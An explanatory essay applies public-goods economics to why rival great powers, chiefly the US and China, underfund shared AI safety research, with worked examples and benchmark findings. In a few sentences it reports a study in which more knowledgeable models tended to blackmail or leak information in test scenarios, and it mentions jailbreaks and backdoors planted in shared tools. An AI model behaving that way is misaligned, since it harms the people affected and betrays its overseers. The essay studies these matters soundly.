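# Great-power competition and the undersupply of shared goods such as AI safety research

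## Why separate states supply too little of a shared good

In economics, a public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot practicably stop anyone from using. Street lighting and a stable climate are examples. When a public good benefits every country no matter who pays for it, each country has a reason to leave the paying to others. The world then gets less of the good than countries would find worth buying together. Some research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is a public good, because once a laboratory publishes a reliable way to check whether an AI system is deceiving its users, laboratories in every country can apply it. Common technical standards are shared goods in much the same sense.

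The United States and China are the two great powers in AI and each other's main rivals. The theory of public goods explains why even countries on the best of terms would fund too little AI safety research. It also gives some idea of when a third party, meaning a state or body outside the rivalry such as the United Kingdom, the European Union or a UN agency, could make up the shortfall.

### Public, club and private goods

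Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether the supplier can shut out people who have not paid (excludability). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both with two neighbours, Bob and Sally. A grain of rice is a private good, because Sally cannot eat it if Bob does, and its owner can refuse to hand it over. A shipload of AI chips is a private good between countries. A film in a cinema is a club good, because a second viewer takes nothing from the first, but the cinema can turn people away. An international club good might be a set of tests for AI models that allied governments share only among themselves. A streetlight is a public good, because Sally can walk home by it without leaving less light for Bob, and he cannot stop her even if he paid for it. The United Nations Development Programme's *Providing global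 public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) gives the Pythagorean theorem as a global example, because any number of builders can use it at once and no government can prevent others from using it.

Nobody can keep boats out of the open sea, but a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the others, so fish there fit none of these descriptions. UNDP therefore distinguishes the "global commons" from global public goods, but notes that protecting a commons from depletion can itself be a public good.

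Excludability is partly a matter of choice. Anyone with a receiver can watch broadcast television, but only subscribers can watch cable. Similarly, a government that classifies a research result turns a possible public good into a club good, and publishing the result does the reverse. Much of the argument over which parts of AI safety work are shared goods depends on whether results are classified or published.

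### How much is enough, and why a state stops sooner

The standard rule for the right amount of a public good comes from a paper that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1954. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, the paper gave no examples of such goods. A year later, probably in answer to critics, Samuelson offered bread as an example of a private good and an outdoor circus or national defence as examples of a public one. The total amount of bread is the sum of what each person eats, while each person consumes the whole amount of defence. Samuelson's 1955 paper, quoted in KEI's *Social Goods*, describes the relation between one person's consumption of a public good and the total as one "of equality rather than of summation".

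Because everyone benefits from the same unit of a shared good, the value of one more unit to the community is the sum of its value to each person. The community should keep adding units until that sum falls to the cost of the next unit. Supply below that level is underprovision.

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten states. Its total value is 300, so the ten should build it. But a state that paid for it alone would lose 70, so no state does. If the ten split the bill equally, each pays 10 and gains 20. But a state that can withhold its share without stopping the project gets the full 30 for nothing. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. Asking each state what the project is worth to it and billing it accordingly does not solve the problem. Samuelson saw that people would hide their true valuations in the hope of free riding,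 and a finance ministry has the same reason to give a low figure.

Most shared goods come in larger or smaller amounts, and then the gap is one of degree. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, sets out a model simple enough to work by hand. Each of $n$ countries chooses a contribution $x_i$, and $X$ is the total. Country $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i = aX - \frac{(k_i + x_i)^2}{2}$$

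so that each unit, whoever provides it, is worth $a$ to every country, while each further unit costs its provider more than the last. The term $k_i$ sets how costly the first unit is. A country acting alone stops when the next unit costs as much as it is worth at home, at $a - k_i$. To maximise the joint payoff it would have to go on to $na - k_i$.

Suppose there are ten countries, with $a = 3$ and $k_i = 0$ for all of them. Acting alone, each contributes 3, when the right amount is 30. Each country's payoff is 85.5 if all contribute 3 and 450 if all contribute 30, so every country would prefer the second outcome. But a country that cuts its contribution to 3 while the other nine stay at 30 gets 814.5.

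Within a country, the government removes the free-rider problem by compulsion, through taxes and regulation, as the IMF (2021) explains. Nobody has that power between countries, so a treaty has to be worth keeping for each member. In Harstad's model of ten countries, this limits voluntary coalitions to at most three members. Suppose three countries have already agreed to contribute what is best for the three together, and a fourth considers joining. If it joined, the other three would each contribute 3 more units, and it would have to raise its own contribution from 3 to 12. The extra 18 units would be worth 54 to it, but its own costs would rise by 67.5, so it stays out. Harstad points out that some real treaties are much larger and that the number three depends on the particular formula, so the figure is best taken as an illustration of how the temptation to stay outside grows with the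 size of the coalition.

### When one state pays for everybody

If one of the ten states valued the project at 120 instead of 30, it would gain 20 by paying the full cost of 100 itself. It would therefore pay, and the other nine would ride free. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group with such a member a "privileged" group. Sometimes a few members can fund the project together. Four states that each value it at 30 would gain 5 apiece by splitting the cost, even if the other six paid nothing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, the smaller group then has its own collective problem, because each of the four would rather be one of the six that pay nothing.

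Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to states, and to NATO in particular. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same defence costs, though Big Atlantis values defence more. Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have bought alone. That is more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. This is the extreme case of crowding out, in which one party contributes less when another gives more. The effect is weaker if a country that has already given up a great deal for defence is less willing to give up more, but the larger ally still contributes more than its share. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share, but the fit is loose, since Portugal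 had the second-smallest economy on the list and spent 7.7 percent.

A privileged group gets some of the good, but not necessarily enough. Big Atlantis stops providing more when another unit is no longer worth the cost to itself, and it doesn't count what that unit would be worth to Little Atlantis. Still, a large state with a large stake can make a big difference. Charles Kindleberger's theory that the world economy needs a leading power to act as its lender of last resort draws on a similar idea.

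### Sum, weakest-link and best-shot goods

In the cases so far, contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often combine in other ways. Suppose three states contribute 5, 3 and 1. If the good depends on the sum, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the world gets 9. If it depends on the smallest contribution, as with controlling an infectious disease that can spread again from the one country that failed to contain it, the world gets 1. If it depends only on the largest contribution, as with deflecting an asteroid, the world gets 5. An asteroid needs to be deflected only once, so this is a best-shot good, and the United States has already tested the technique on its own.

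Suppose ten identical states share a weakest-link good. All ten must spend to raise the level by one unit, so the joint cost is ten times the cost to one state, and the joint benefit is ten times the benefit to one. A self-interested state therefore chooses the same level as the ten would together, provided it trusts the others to keep up. It cannot free ride, because any cut it makes lowers the level it receives. With a best-shot good, by contrast, a state that expects another to outspend it gains nothing by contributing. Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the predicted pattern in the laboratory. They also found that people generally free ride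 far less than traditional theory predicts, so the arithmetic above is only a rough guide to behavior.

UNDP is more hopeful about best-shot goods, and expects somebody to supply them if one capable country has a strong enough interest. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, because one rich state may well produce the good, as in a privileged group, and still produce much less of it than its value to everybody would justify. The world could also lose the good if that state loses interest.

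The optimism about weakest-link goods depends on states being alike, but real states differ in means and motives. Wild polio survives in a few small areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and a single government that refuses to take part can spoil the result for all. Richer countries can pay to bring the weakest up to standard, but since their payments add up, each can free ride by leaving the others to pay. UNDP saw this happen with Covid-19 vaccines.

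The economist Scott Barrett's longer list, which AI Impacts (2016) applied to advanced AI, adds two kinds of shared goods. One requires countries to refrain from something, such as nuclear testing, and the other requires them all to do the same thing, such as follow a common standard. Once enough countries have adopted a standard, it needs little enforcement, because a country that departs from it mainly inconveniences itself.

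### What rivalry adds

States can undersupply a shared good without any hostility between them. The ten states in the first example would leave the project unbuilt even if they were on close terms. Rivalry adds considerations beyond those in ordinary free riding.

One is that a state may care partly about its relative gain, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. Lecture notes on Olson from MIT OpenCourseWare give concern for relative gains as one reason why a common interest can go unserved even among rational and fully informed actors, and call this "arguably true" of international affairs. In the earlier example, one state values the project at 120 and nine others receive 30 for nothing. If one of the nine is its rival, and the first state counts the rival's gain as an equal loss to itself, the project is worth only 90 to it and it no longer pays. It would still pay if it counted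 less than two-thirds of the rival's gain as a loss. A state may also welcome its rival's gain. If an accident in the rival's laboratories would do damage abroad, the state may be glad to see the rival use a safety method that the state funded.

Money spent on the shared good also can't be spent on the contest. For Olson and Zeckhauser, a nation that buys defence has to weigh it against the other things it gives up. For a state in a contest, those things include ground lost to the rival. If spending 100 on the contest would bring advantages worth 130, the state will choose that over the project worth 120, even if it does not care at all what the rival gets from the project. The same applies to scarce researchers and computing power.

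Rivalry may also increase the supply of shared goods. UNDP notes that a country might provide a best-shot good to demonstrate leadership, and having a rival strengthens that motive. The effect is clearer for goods that a state shares only with its allies, since they buy these goods because of a common opponent. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that Britain did not relax its war effort as American strength grew between 1941 and 1944, although their model would have predicted that it would in quieter times. But allied strength is at best a club good that does not benefit the opponent, so more of it does not mean a larger supply of goods that both sides could use.

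If the United States and China spend less on AI safety than Samuelson's rule would require, that is not by itself evidence that rivalry reduces spending. States that were indifferent to each other would also fall short of the rule, and where free riding has already reduced supply to zero, rivalry cannot reduce it further. Rivalry can do the most harm where some state would otherwise have paid for the good. AI Impacts had such a case in mind when it judged that, if governments led the development of superintelligent AI, they would probably make a substantial attempt at the technical safety problems as long as they were not racing each other.

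To judge the effect of rivalry, the evidence would have to show whether the same two powers, as rich as they are now and with as much at stake, would fund more of the safety work that both can use if they were not rivals. Nobody can observe that world directly, and governments that felt no rivalry might also spend less on AI altogether, including on safety.

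## Which parts of AI safety work are shared goods

"AI safety" includes both a mathematical proof that anyone can download and the filter that keeps one company's chatbot from helping a criminal. A country willing to share the proof might refuse to share the filter. The table sorts five common items by the tests above.

| Item | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | How contributions combine |
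|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | No | Only until publication | Best-shot for breakthroughs, otherwise sum |
| Evaluation tools | Software no, test questions sometimes | Yes, by not releasing them | Best-shot for software, sum for coverage |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, until somebody publishes them | Sum, with a weakest-link side |
| Staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private inputs, which add up within a project |
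| Safeguards inside one company's model | No | From the safeguard yes, from the protection no | Roughly weakest-link |

Research findings come closest to the textbook public good. Once one laboratory publishes a breakthrough, a second laboratory that discovers the same thing adds nothing, which makes the breakthrough a "best-shot" good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a report by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing-based Concordia AI and other institutions, gives formal verification as a possible example. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The researchers expect findings to spread even where patents delay them, because open publication has been the norm in the field. That norm may be weakening, and panelists quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* complained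 that developers now document their models' limits and test results less thoroughly than before.

Evaluation tools are public if their makers release them. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, publishes a software toolkit called Inspect, which a network of national institutes used in a joint trial (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Test questions are harder to share safely. Once they enter a model's training data, its score on them no longer means much, so one developer's carelessness can spoil the questions for everyone.

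Each incident report adds to what others know, and nobody else can fill the gap left by a country that reports nothing. But the incentives to report are poor. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure makes the wider ecosystem safer, while whoever discloses it bears the burden and may show attackers where to strike. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press didn't cover.

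Staff and computing power are ordinary private goods, but they are the inputs from which the non-rival items come.

A company can keep the technique behind its model's safeguard secret, but it can't limit the protection to its own customers. If the safeguard stops someone from preparing a cyberattack, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing. An attacker blocked by one model will try the least protected model that is capable enough, so the weakest-link rule roughly applies. Models that anyone can download and retrain are a difficult case, and Concordia AI's summary of a workshop in Singapore describes reducing their risks as an open problem.

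Blomquist and colleagues divide this work into three layers. The technical layer covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with the tests and protocols that support them. The knowledge layer consists of scientific understanding, and the institutional layer consists of governance arrangements, such as procedures for responding to incidents. Every layer mixes things that are available to everyone with things that are not. For example, any government can copy an incident-response procedure, but the specialists who can run it are scarce. The report therefore distinguishes the core good, safe and controllable AI, from the tools that help to produce it. A state can keep the tools to itself, but it cannot stop its neighbours from benefiting when a disaster is avoided.

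### The "global public good" label

The best-known statements that AI safety is a global public good come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. At its first meeting, in Oxford, IDAIS (2023) used the phrase and asked for advances in safety to be "shared widely". *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024), from a meeting in Venice, argues more fully that loss of control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. It concludes that states should "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their contest over capabilities.

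The Venice statement makes three proposals. States would agree on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting and contingency plans. Developers whose models pass set capability thresholds would have to make a quantitative case that their systems are safe before deploying them. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and verification through global funds, which should grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the scientists' effort to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein asked colleagues from East and West to warn of nuclear weapons together. Participants at a later meeting, in Shanghai in 2025, again urged international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate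 extreme risks*.

Policy documents agree more on the term "public good" than on what countries should pay for. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice text with three other documents from 2024. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed during the UN General Assembly, applies the term to scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report presented in Shanghai applies it to the capacity to govern AI, and a UN advisory body extended it to institutions and infrastructure for development.

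One objection to calling AI safety a shared good is that responsibility for it may become too diffuse. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced systems, and it is natural to hold them responsible for making those systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues worry that the label could dilute this responsibility. It could also discourage companies from doing safety research if others expect them to give away results they alone paid for. Their answer is to start with national measures. Nuclear safety, for instance, developed mainly through national regulation, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States before it influenced international standards. Concordia AI's workshop summary similarly favours a tiered division of responsibility among companies, governments and international bodies. The Venice statement already proposes part of such a division,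 since it would require developers to demonstrate safety to their own national authorities and undergo independent audits. The label seems harmless in this respect as long as somebody also specifies what each party must do.

Calling AI safety a shared good can also serve powerful states. Critics of climate diplomacy have argued that apparently neutral frameworks let rich countries impose uniform duties for a problem that those countries did most to create. Developing countries could suspect the same of AI safety rules, which might slow their access to the technology while the leading states keep their advantage. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries owe different amounts, and Blomquist and colleagues would add help building technical capacity. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance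 Can't Belong to a Few* recommends an independent international scientific foundation, so that a few governments do not settle the terms in private. These proposals aim to share the burden fairly, but the leading states may not accept them. Still, the objection doesn't show that the good is less public. A rule that a great power writes to suit itself may still protect others, much as the largest member of Olson's privileged group benefits the rest.

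Economists might object that much safety work pays for itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why it should. Buyers pay less for products they know to be dangerous, an accident damages a company's reputation, and courts and regulators can impose further costs. If markets worked well and everyone knew the expected harm, companies would invest the right amount without help.

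Askell and colleagues then explain why this probably falls short for AI. Few buyers can judge the safety of a complex model. Harm to people who are not customers may cost the company nothing, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians who didn't choose the car. Careful testing also takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to market gains a lasting lead, although they acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, similarly said at a discussion covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* that markets reward speed and scale, while governments have to manage the risk. So the objection holds for safety that customers notice and can pay for, but not for the protection of outsiders, who include most people in other countries.

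### Safety work that makes systems more capable

Companies often recover what they spend on safety work because it makes their products better. But that same improvement gives a state a reason not to share the work with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a "safety-capability paradox," in which safety measures often need advanced capabilities and progress on safety can also advance capabilities.

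They list work that they consider clearly separable from capabilities:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content
- protocols for testing safety properties
- incident response and documentation
- tools for auditing and explaining a system's behaviour
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

The list of entangled work includes alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI, evaluations that require sophisticated AI reasoning, improvements in reliability, and scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors). The boundary between entangled and separable work is blurry. Evaluation is on both lists, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, appears once as an example of work that could enable riskier applications and elsewhere as an example of credibly separable work.

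Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such judgements with measurement. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and standardised them into a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then found the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most, and took

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

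as the general capability of model $i$. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Finally they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
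|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to human-written prompts that try to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
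| Lack of knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. This lets developers present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

This pattern affects who will pay for safety work. A company that trains a more capable model for commercial reasons will probably raise its score on a test like TruthfulQA without trying. It will not get resistance to jailbreaks that way, so somebody has to work on that deliberately. But a government cannot use these figures to judge whether a published safety method would strengthen its rival. They show that capable models do well on certain tests, while the rival's gain depends on how much safety research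 improves capability. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique that also improves performance. Correlating the scores of finished models cannot show how common such cases are.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception and seemed to measure something distinct. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This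 score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of metric can also create or remove the link between safety scores and general capability in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. In one test, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. On the test's headline metric, a program that always answers "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research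 on agents, reports that safety training reduced vulnerability by much more than general gains in capability would predict. The entanglement of safety with capability therefore depends on the technique and the test, so a government that wanted to share safety work would have to check each one.

### What a rival would hesitate to share

Bucknall and colleagues examined what could go wrong if geopolitical rivals cooperated on each of four areas of AI safety work. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It might also reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. Their answers are expert judgements, and they did not estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area.

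Verification was assessed favourably. It means checking a claim about an AI system or a data centre, such as how much computing power a training run used, and a reliable method for doing this does not reveal how to train a better model. However, inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a rival could build a flaw into the verification tools that let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", were also assessed favourably because they mostly codify what both sides already know.

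They judged shared infrastructure and evaluations to be harder cases. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train dangerous systems. Evaluators often need techniques for getting the best possible performance out of a model, and the same techniques can improve the model in use. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple prompt of this kind. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber weapons may reveal what a government knows about those weapons or about its own weak points. But general toolkits such as Inspect and tests for false or biased content carry little of this risk.

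A rival would have the least reason to withhold verification methods, incident definitions, general testing software, and findings about model behaviour that do not also improve performance. American and Chinese scientists already publish together, and China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. States have reasons both to share and to withhold incident reports. Zhang and Du argue that both governments want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software, and that this requires neither trust nor access to the other's best models. But a state would probably withhold the details of a weakness it had not yet fixed.

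A state would hesitate most to share staff and computing power, techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, weapons-related tests, and methods that make systems more reliable or easier to direct. It would probably also hesitate to share how a leading company's safeguards work, since those details could help an attacker get around them. But if good safeguards on a rival's models would make the state safer too, it has to weigh that protection against whatever the rival learns.

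Rivalry can therefore reduce the supply of safety work in two ways. Companies have commercial reasons to fund work that also improves their products, but they or their governments may keep the results from the rival country. Work that is safe to share often earns its producer little, so it depends more on public money and on researchers whom the competition could draw away.

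## Models of what rival states contribute

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who had studied the depression of the 1930s, treated a stable and open world economy as a public good. He concluded from the free-rider problem that it needs one leading power: "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) sets out his reasoning. In a world of small and medium-sized countries, each knows that its own contribution will hardly change the outcome, so too little of the good is supplied. Only a hegemon, a state far more powerful than any other, has both the means and the motive to supply it alone.

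The job is expensive because the hegemon has to keep its own market open during recessions, supply a currency that other countries can trade in, lend in a crisis and invest in poorer countries. Kindleberger thought Britain had done this in the late nineteenth century. Between the world wars, Britain no longer could, and the United States was unwilling to.

The political scientist Joseph Nye later named this danger the "Kindleberger trap". Shortly before Donald Trump first took office, Nye (2017) warned that China might turn out "too weak rather than too strong", and so fail to supply what a leading power should. Chi Hung Kwan, of the Japanese research institute RIETI, applies the idea to 2025, when the United States raised trade barriers and left international organisations while China could not take over. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) describes a leadership vacuum coinciding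 with conflict between major powers.

Kindleberger's theory is only about the lack of a state to provide shared goods, which is a different problem from conflict between states. It concerns states' size and what they are willing to pay for, so it would apply equally to states that liked each other. Bocconi University's *The US, China and the Kindleberger Trap* warns that the United States and China could manage their relations well enough to avoid a war and still leave the world without a supplier of financial stability or climate protection. In that version, the trap occurs only if there is also no broad group of countries able to provide these goods.

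### Whether a small group can replace the leader

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group, with a fairer division of the costs and benefits. Kindleberger's conclusion holds only if the good really is public and states cannot act collectively, and Snidal thought the second assumption would often fail.

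Suppose the project from the first section, which cost 100, is worth 120 to a hegemon, which pays for it alone. The hegemon then declines until it values the project at only 90, while a rising state comes to value it at 60. Neither will now pay the full 100, so without an agreement the project lapses, as Kindleberger would expect. But the project is worth 150 to the two states together, and both gain if the hegemon pays 60 and the rising state pays 40. The hegemon gains more than before (30 instead of 20) because it no longer pays the whole cost.

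Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), explained how such bargains might survive without a hegemon to enforce them. International institutions give governments information about what others are doing and make further agreements easier to reach, so states have reason to keep the institutions after the power that founded them declines. Keohane had already noted in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that large actors have more reason than small ones to supply collective goods and to organise their supply. Hausken and Plümper, in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, give a game-theoretic model in which several leaders supply such goods jointly. Hovi and Rasch, in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation* (1986), agreed with Snidal's conclusion but thought his argument for it was unsound and offered a different model to support it.

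History provided a rough test. By the mid-1970s Kindleberger and two political scientists, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, all believed that the United States had lost its dominance. They predicted a less open and less stable world economy, and did not expect joint action by the United States, western Europe and Japan to prevent it. According to Webb and Krasner, the United States' share of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, fell from 57.7 percent in 1953 to 40.4 percent in 1970. Its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from about 50 percent in 1950 to 15.5 percent. Yet trade kept growing faster than output, and the system did not collapse.

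This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems. The American decline had largely stopped by the early 1970s. In 1986 the United States still produced 39.8 percent of the OECD's output and had by far the largest economy in the world, so a defender of Kindleberger could reply that it was still the hegemon. The other members of the small group were also American allies. Their success is little evidence of whether two rivals could strike a similar bargain, because the old leader and the newcomer in the example need to trust each other to pay.

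In Gilpin and Krasner's version of the theory, rivalry matters because an open economy can make every state richer but benefit some more than others. Kindleberger had assumed that all countries want an open economy but fail to organise it. Gilpin and Krasner argued that a powerful state will restrict trade if it sees unequal gains as a threat to its security, even if doing so makes it poorer. A hegemon doesn't need to worry about this because its lead is large. Webb and Krasner observed that later debate had largely ignored this version of the theory, including the question of relative gains.

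More recent work on the United States and China is divided. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* argues that the two are "dual hegemons". Despite their rivalry, both for now supply global public goods that encourage other states to keep barriers to trade and investment low. Broner, Martin and colleagues are less hopeful in *Hegemonic Globalization*. In their theory, countries trade more when their policies and regulations are alike, and a hegemon makes them more alike by promoting its own. A world with one hegemon therefore tends towards openness, while a shift to several powers can split it, which particularly harms the declining hegemon. This mechanism is most directly relevant to common technical standards.

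### When giving costs power

In *Power Rivalry and Failures in International Cooperation*, Banerjee, Edenhofer and Kornek (2025) model how countries that are rivals for power decide how much to contribute voluntarily to a global public good. In equilibrium, when no country wants to change its contribution given what the others give, the contributors are either a single hegemon or a group of hegemonic states, depending on the characteristics of the good.

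Banerjee and colleagues show that countries' total contributions to a shared good can fall when their assets all increase equally, even though they all want the good. The hegemonic states lose relative power and cut their contributions. "Equally" must mean by the same amount, since growth by the same percentage would leave relative positions unchanged. A fall in inequality between countries can also reduce the total.

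A simple arithmetic example, which is not the paper's model, shows how this could happen. Suppose a leader and a rival divide influence in proportion to the resources each keeps for itself, and the leader considers giving 10 units to a shared good.

| Resources of leader and rival | Leader's share of influence before giving | After giving 10 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 83.3% | 81.8% | 1.5 |
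| 120 and 40 (both have grown by 20) | 75.0% | 73.3% | 1.7 |
| 80 and 40 (same total as the first row, less unequal) | 66.7% | 63.6% | 3.0 |
| 60 and 60 (same total, equal) | 50.0% | 45.5% | 4.5 |

If the good is worth as much to the leader as 1.6 points of influence, the leader provides it in the first row but in none of the others, even though both states are richer in the second row than in the first. The rival will not provide it either. In the first row, the rival would lose 7.6 points by making the same contribution, five times what the leader would lose. This difference also shows why the strongest states tend to be the contributors in such a world.

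Growth doesn't always have this effect. If both states in the first row grew by 100 instead of 20, the leader would lose only 1.2 points by giving 10, because 10 would be small relative to their resources. This is consistent with Banerjee and colleagues, who say only that supply "may go down". Falling inequality is more damaging in this example. With total resources fixed, the leader's loss from a given gift rises in proportion to the rival's resources, and is three times as large at parity as in the first row.

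Banerjee and colleagues suggest that recent shifts in the world economy may explain declining contributions to climate change mitigation, peacekeeping and foreign aid. Their model shows that this explanation is coherent, but other causes, such as a change of government in a donor country, could produce the same decline. For AI, the reasoning implies that as China closes the gap with the United States, each researcher or computing cluster the United States diverts to shared safety work weakens its relative position more, even if American officials value that work as much as ever.

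### An illustration with two states

A state that contributes to a shared good may lose ground to its rivals, but it may also win admiration. The following illustrative formula includes both effects.

State 1 gives $g_1$ units to a shared good and state 2 gives $g_2$, so the total is $G = g_1 + g_2$. Each state values the total at $a \ln G$, where $a$ measures how much it cares about the good. The logarithm means that each further unit is worth less than the one before. A unit costs its giver 1. Each state also minds falling behind its rival in resources, with weight $r$, and gains standing from giving more than its rival, with weight $s$. State 1's payoff is then

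$$u_1 = a \ln G - g_1 - r(g_1 - g_2) + s(g_1 - g_2)$$

and state 2's is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

Suppose state 1 gives one more small unit while state 2's gift stays the same. The larger total is worth an extra $a/G$ to state 1. The unit itself costs 1, state 1 falls behind by a further unit, which costs $r$, and it gains $s$ in standing. It goes on giving until the benefit has shrunk to the net cost:

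$$\frac{a}{G} = 1 + r - s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G = \frac{a}{1 + r - s}$$

State 2 faces the same condition, so this is the equilibrium supply. The condition determines only the total, and the two states could divide that total between them in any way.

The best amount for both states together is the $G$ that maximizes the sum of their payoffs. One state's lead is the other's deficit, so the terms with $r$ and $s$ cancel in the sum, leaving $2a \ln G - G$. This is largest when $2a/G = 1$, or $G = 2a$. The table uses $a = 60$ and an equal split of the cost.

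| Case | $r$ | $s$ | Supply | Payoff of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 215.7 |
| Fear of falling behind | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 201.3 |
| Fear of falling behind and desire for standing | 0.5 | 0.75 | 80 | 222.9 |
| Joint optimum | any | any | 120 | 227.2 |

Even without rivalry, free riding halves the supply. Fear of falling behind cuts the remainder by a third. Both states give the same amount, so neither falls behind, but each gives less because it would fall behind if it gave more. The desire for standing has the opposite effect. Each state gives more to try to get ahead, and although neither succeeds, supply rises to 80, more than two friendly states would provide.

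Rivalry therefore lowers supply when giving weakens the giver, and raises it when giving is visible and admired. If $r$ and $s$ are equal, rivalry has no effect on supply. The states reach the optimum if $s$ exceeds $r$ by exactly one half. If the gap is larger, they give too much, so a contest for prestige can waste money even when the cause is good. With $r = 0.5$ and $s = 1.25$, for example, supply is 240 and each state's payoff falls to 208.8, which is lower than it would be without rivalry.

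The weight $r$ can also represent the other cost of rivalry, which is that money a state gives to the shared good can't be spent on the contest. If a unit spent on the contest brings an advantage worth 1.5, then giving that unit to the shared good costs the state 1.5 instead of 1, and supply is again 40. For AI safety, the scarce input is often computing power or skilled staff, so $r$ may be large even where the sums of money are small.

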